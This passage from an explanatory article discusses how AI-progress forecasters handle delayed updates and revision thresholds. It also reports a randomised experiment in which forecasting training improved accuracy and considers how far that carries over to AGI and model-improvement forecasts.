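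The group struggled to keep to its schedule. The next two updates came out in August and November, and the group called them Q2.5 and Q3.5. Even when updates are on time, a forecast can be out of date for three months after important news, and forecasters may be tempted to change it because readers expect a change. They can avoid most of the delay by also revising whenever a result falls outside a range they set in advance. But if the range is too narrow, they will be back to reacting to every launch.

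Training is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. In the geopolitical tournament, about half the participants took an hour of training in using base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining conflicting sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. The researchers write in Scientific American that trained participants also revised more often and in smaller steps, although the course was not designed to make them do so. The benefit for AGI forecasts is uncertain because there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to calculate a base rate from. The training should be more useful for predicting how much the next model will improve on the last, since forecasters can look at dozens of earlier releases.
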